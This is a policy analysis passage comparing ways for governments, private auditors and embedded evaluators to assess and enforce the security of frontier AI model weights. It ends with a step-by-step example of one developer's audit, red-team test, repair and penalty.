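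Mitch and colleagues don't recommend one of the four options over the others. They say the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous officials think AI could become and whether market incentives are enough. The options can also be combined. For example, the government could put security conditions in its contracts while Congress debates a law. Developers would need intelligence warnings under any of the four.

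### Private auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private organisations verify developers' claims using confidential information. The audits would cover theft of models and user data, misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI models or other products, so they know the work at first hand but also have a professional interest in demand for audits.

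The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be, not how secure the developer is. For example, an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer has reached only SL2.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | What the audit could show about weight security | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The model through an API, and a few internal documents | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Already possible |
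| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Internal records, samples of logs, staff interviews | Basic failures in the areas sampled | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision | Whether protections work as described, barring very sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Whether the company is deliberately deceiving auditors | Possibly late 2027 |

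Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Neither level provides much assurance about weight security. An auditor at AAL-2 might find accounts without multifactor authentication, but would miss a forgotten copy of the weights on a system outside the sample. A regulator that wants all systems searched for such copies needs AAL-3.

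Brundage and colleagues' argument for auditing whole companies applies especially well to security. A developer may protect its public service carefully and leave its training machines exposed, so an auditor who examined only the service would correctly find it secure but give a misleading impression of the company's security. They note that at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

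Auditors could protect the evidence by working on the developer's premises or on monitored computers, and by letting only some of the team see the most sensitive material. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do. The audit's conclusion would lapse when the facts it relied on changed, for example when the developer moved its model weights to another cloud provider.

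Independence is hard to arrange. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They would still let recent employees do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors.

Auditors should not depend on a single client. Other fields typically cap one client's share of an auditor's fees at 10 or 15 percent. A firm that audited only five frontier developers for equal fees would get 20 percent of its fees from each, so it would need other customers or a looser limit.

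Even an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may worry about losing next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues therefore want alternatives to payment by the audited company, and at AAL-3 they insist on them. For example, developers could pay into a fund that the regulator uses to hire an auditor of its choice.

They also propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee auditors of company accounts. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and withdraw accreditation from a firm that did poor work. The government would approve its standards, but as a non-profit it could pay its staff more than a federal agency can.

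Private auditors can't require developers to fix the problems they find. Transformer reports that a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have CAISI license auditors and require frontier developers to have one, but would not make developers follow the auditor's recommendations. The White House Accord and Illinois's audit law don't give auditors that power either.

### Evaluators inside the companies

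In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. These evaluators belong to an outside organisation but work inside the developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Amodei's essay is about the speed of AI development, so the evaluators may concentrate on what new models can do. It is unclear whether their remit includes the security of the weights.

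Evaluators embedded in AI companies could see how people work on ordinary days, as the NRC's resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. But the NRC's inspectors work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas an evaluator who is there only because the company agreed may have to leave if it changes its mind. A permanent place at the company also isn't enough for AAL-3, which requires that evaluators have authority to examine anything and be paid by someone other than the company.

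The evaluators would also add to the security risk, because each would be another insider with access to sensitive systems. They should have no permission to copy weights, and the developer should log what they do.

A government could make embedded evaluators much more useful for security by ensuring that their contracts let them examine weight storage and the cluster's access settings, read the company's own red-team reports, and tell a regulator about a serious fault without the company's approval.

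### A security agency or a civilian one

The case for putting a security agency in charge is that it knows how states attack. The Defense Department's NSA-certified red teams have also worked with national laboratories and universities on AI assessments since at least 2022, according to Mitch and colleagues. Belfield expects developers to need help from intelligence agencies at SL4 and SL5.

But these teams have trouble keeping staff and already face high demand from the armed forces. Military tests could easily take priority over a developer's.

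A civilian body like CAISI has engineers who understand large models, and five developers already work with it. It could hire more openly and explain its decisions in public. But CAISI can't currently fine developers, and they might trust it less and become much more guarded if it could.

Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Energy, State or War Department, because Commerce's task of promoting growth could conflict with safety. A move might bring CAISI closer to secure buildings and people with security clearances, but the centre could also lose some of its AI specialists, who are hard to replace.

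For a mandatory regime, a civilian regulator is the better choice. It would make the legal decisions, and the NSA and CISA would supply intelligence and red teams. The regulator would need a legal right to a set number of tests each year, or its requests would compete with the agencies' other work. Under a purely voluntary system, the case for choosing CISA or the NSA is stronger, because the government would mostly be offering warnings and technical help.

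### Nevo's national programme

Nevo proposes a programme of two to three years to make SL5 possible, coordinated by the National Security Council and the White House science office. It would spread the work among agencies:

- The NSA and CISA would help companies search their software for flaws.
- DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop easier ways to prove that software behaves as intended.
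- CISA or CAISI would run sites where specialists attack AI hardware to find its weaknesses.
- CISA and DCSA would design screening for staff with sensitive access.
- CAISI and the defence and energy departments would study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible.

After pilot projects, the Defense Department or the Energy Department would lead construction of full-scale SL5 data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the centres and run them in partnership with companies, as it does with the national laboratories.

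Nevo argues that the market won't produce this security because a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a stolen or sabotaged model, and one that spends heavily on security alone may fall behind its rivals. He wants the protections ready in case the country needs them. He leaves open whether the government would require developers to use them, encourage them with incentives or rely on volunteers.

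The plan would also have the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA lead realistic attacks on strategically important AI systems every three months. The attackers would use secret software flaws, physical break-ins, deception and insiders' passwords. Developers would have to fix critical faults quickly.

Such attacks would be difficult to carry out at that pace. If each one took eight months, as CISA's exercise at the federal agency did, four a year at each of five developers would occupy more than 13 teams full-time. Shorter attacks would need fewer teams but give them less chance of finding a well-hidden weakness. The CIA's part would also need legal work, because a 1947 law denies the agency police powers and internal security functions.

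Government ownership also creates a conflict of interest. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so if that department built the data centres, the NSA would be testing its parent department's work. Inspectors from outside the department should therefore take part.

### The designs side by side

| Design | Sets the standard | Sees the evidence | Tests the defences | Can compel repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
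| Mandatory federal regime | Commerce Department regulator | The regulator | NSA or CISA | The regulator, through fines or a halt |
| Authorisation for federal use | FedRAMP's office | A private assessor and the office | The private assessor | The office can only withdraw authorisation |
| Industry certification | The consortium | Private auditors and a committee | Private auditors | The consortium can only withdraw the certificate |
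| Voluntary cooperation | NIST, as guidance | Officials, if the developer agrees | NSA or CISA, on request | Nobody |
| Private auditing | Laws, industry practice and the company's own policies | The auditor, the company's board and sometimes a regulator | The auditor and its subcontractors | Nobody, unless a law adds the power |
| Embedded evaluators | Unclear | The evaluators, as far as the company allows | Unclear | Nobody |
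| Nevo's programme | SL5 is the goal | Government red teams | NSA, Cyber Command and CIA | Repairs would be compulsory, but Nevo names no law for this |

### Objections and replies

Critics of regulation worry first about cost and delay. The assessments would be cheap, but meeting a strict standard would cost much more and could slow research.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should spend freely on their own expertise but put almost no burden on developers until the need for regulation is clear. It points out that capable institutions take years to build, which is a good reason to hire and train assessors now. The argument for waiting is weaker for theft, because a later law can stop a company from selling a dangerous product but can't retrieve stolen weights.

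Regulation can also favour large firms. Mitch and colleagues cite earlier research in which many companies with fewer than 50 employees said that defence security rules kept them out of government work. Belfield replies that only a handful of very large companies can afford frontier training, and that compliance would cost a small fraction of what they spend. This argument holds for a rule whose threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP and rises as computing gets cheaper, but not for the lower tiers in Mitch and colleagues' sketch, which would also cover small companies.

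Rules may also be out of date soon after officials write them. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once. Congress could avoid this by putting only the required outcome in the law and letting the regulator update the list of controls. NIST is trying to move faster by publishing very early drafts of AI standards, although Mitch and colleagues warn that it could settle on a method before anyone knows which works best. Some requirements should last longer than others. A limit on outbound data will be useful for as long as weights are large files, while a rule about a particular chip feature may be obsolete in two years.

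A regulator can also become too close to the companies it oversees, especially when its staff hope to work for them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the body supervising auditors have several funding sources and many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Political pressure is a separate danger, as the leadership turnover at CAISI showed. A law defining the regulator's duties would make it harder to sideline. Lawmakers could also give its leaders fixed terms and require notice to Congress whenever a political official overrules an inspector.

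The same officials may also have to both help and punish developers. Mitch and colleagues found that auditors in other industries often act as advisers, which helps companies close gaps. But in the arrangement they sketch, one team of officials would support developers, help write their security plans, review those plans and inspect the results. An official who helped write a plan will be slow to call it inadequate, and a developer may hide a problem from an adviser whose report could lead to a fine. Congress could give the advisory work to CISA and leave penalties to the regulator. CISA's advisers would need permission to keep most of what they learn confidential, with an exception for faults that put the model's weights in immediate danger.

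Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer, because the public can't judge a regulator whose reports it never sees. Mitch and colleagues would publish a yearly summary without company names, but with only five frontier developers, readers could often guess which company was meant. The regulator could also name companies that break the rules and describe what they had failed to fix. This would put pressure on those companies, but it would also help attackers find their weaknesses.

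A safer rule would be to publish the details only after the repair. Until then, the regulator could say when it last tested each developer and whether any repair was overdue. The GAO and a few members of Congress with clearances could read the full reports and check whether the regulator had treated any company more leniently than the others.

### One developer, from registration to repair

If Congress adopted the division of labour recommended above and a developer planned to train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the assessment could run as follows.

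1. **Registration.** Before training starts, the developer tells the civilian regulator how much compute it expects to use and where the chips are.
2. **Threat.** The NSA briefs the regulator and the developer's cleared security staff on likely attackers. The regulator requires protection against OC3 from the start and OC4 by a fixed date.
3. **Plan.** The developer writes a security plan with advice from CISA. The regulator's own engineers approve it or send it back.
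4. **Audit.** The regulator chooses an accredited private auditor and pays it from a fund that all developers contribute to. The auditor spends three months on the premises, checking controls, access logs and the cluster's settings.
5. **Inspection.** The regulator's inspectors visit the data centre and compare the plan with what people do there.
6. **Attack.** A joint NSA and CISA team starts with an ordinary employee's account. In the fifth month it takes a dummy file out through a network that engineers use to repair machines, which has no limit on outbound data.
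7. **Report.** The team tells the developer's control group the same day, and the regulator soon after.
8. **Repair.** The regulator orders the developer to disconnect the repair network at once and install a hardware limit within 30 days. Officials check progress every week, because the monthly meetings that Mitch and colleagues suggest could leave the first check until the deadline.
9. **Retest.** A different government team tries the same route and looks for similar ones.
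10. **Penalty.** If the developer misses the deadline, the regulator fines it and orders it to move the weights to isolated storage.
11. **Publication.** Once the route is closed, the regulator announces that it found a critical fault and how long the repair took.

The developer might dispute the finding, for example by arguing that the account it gave the testers had more access than a normal employee's. It should be able to correct factual errors and appeal to a panel that includes engineers. The repair network should stay disconnected during the appeal, because a real attacker could use the same route.
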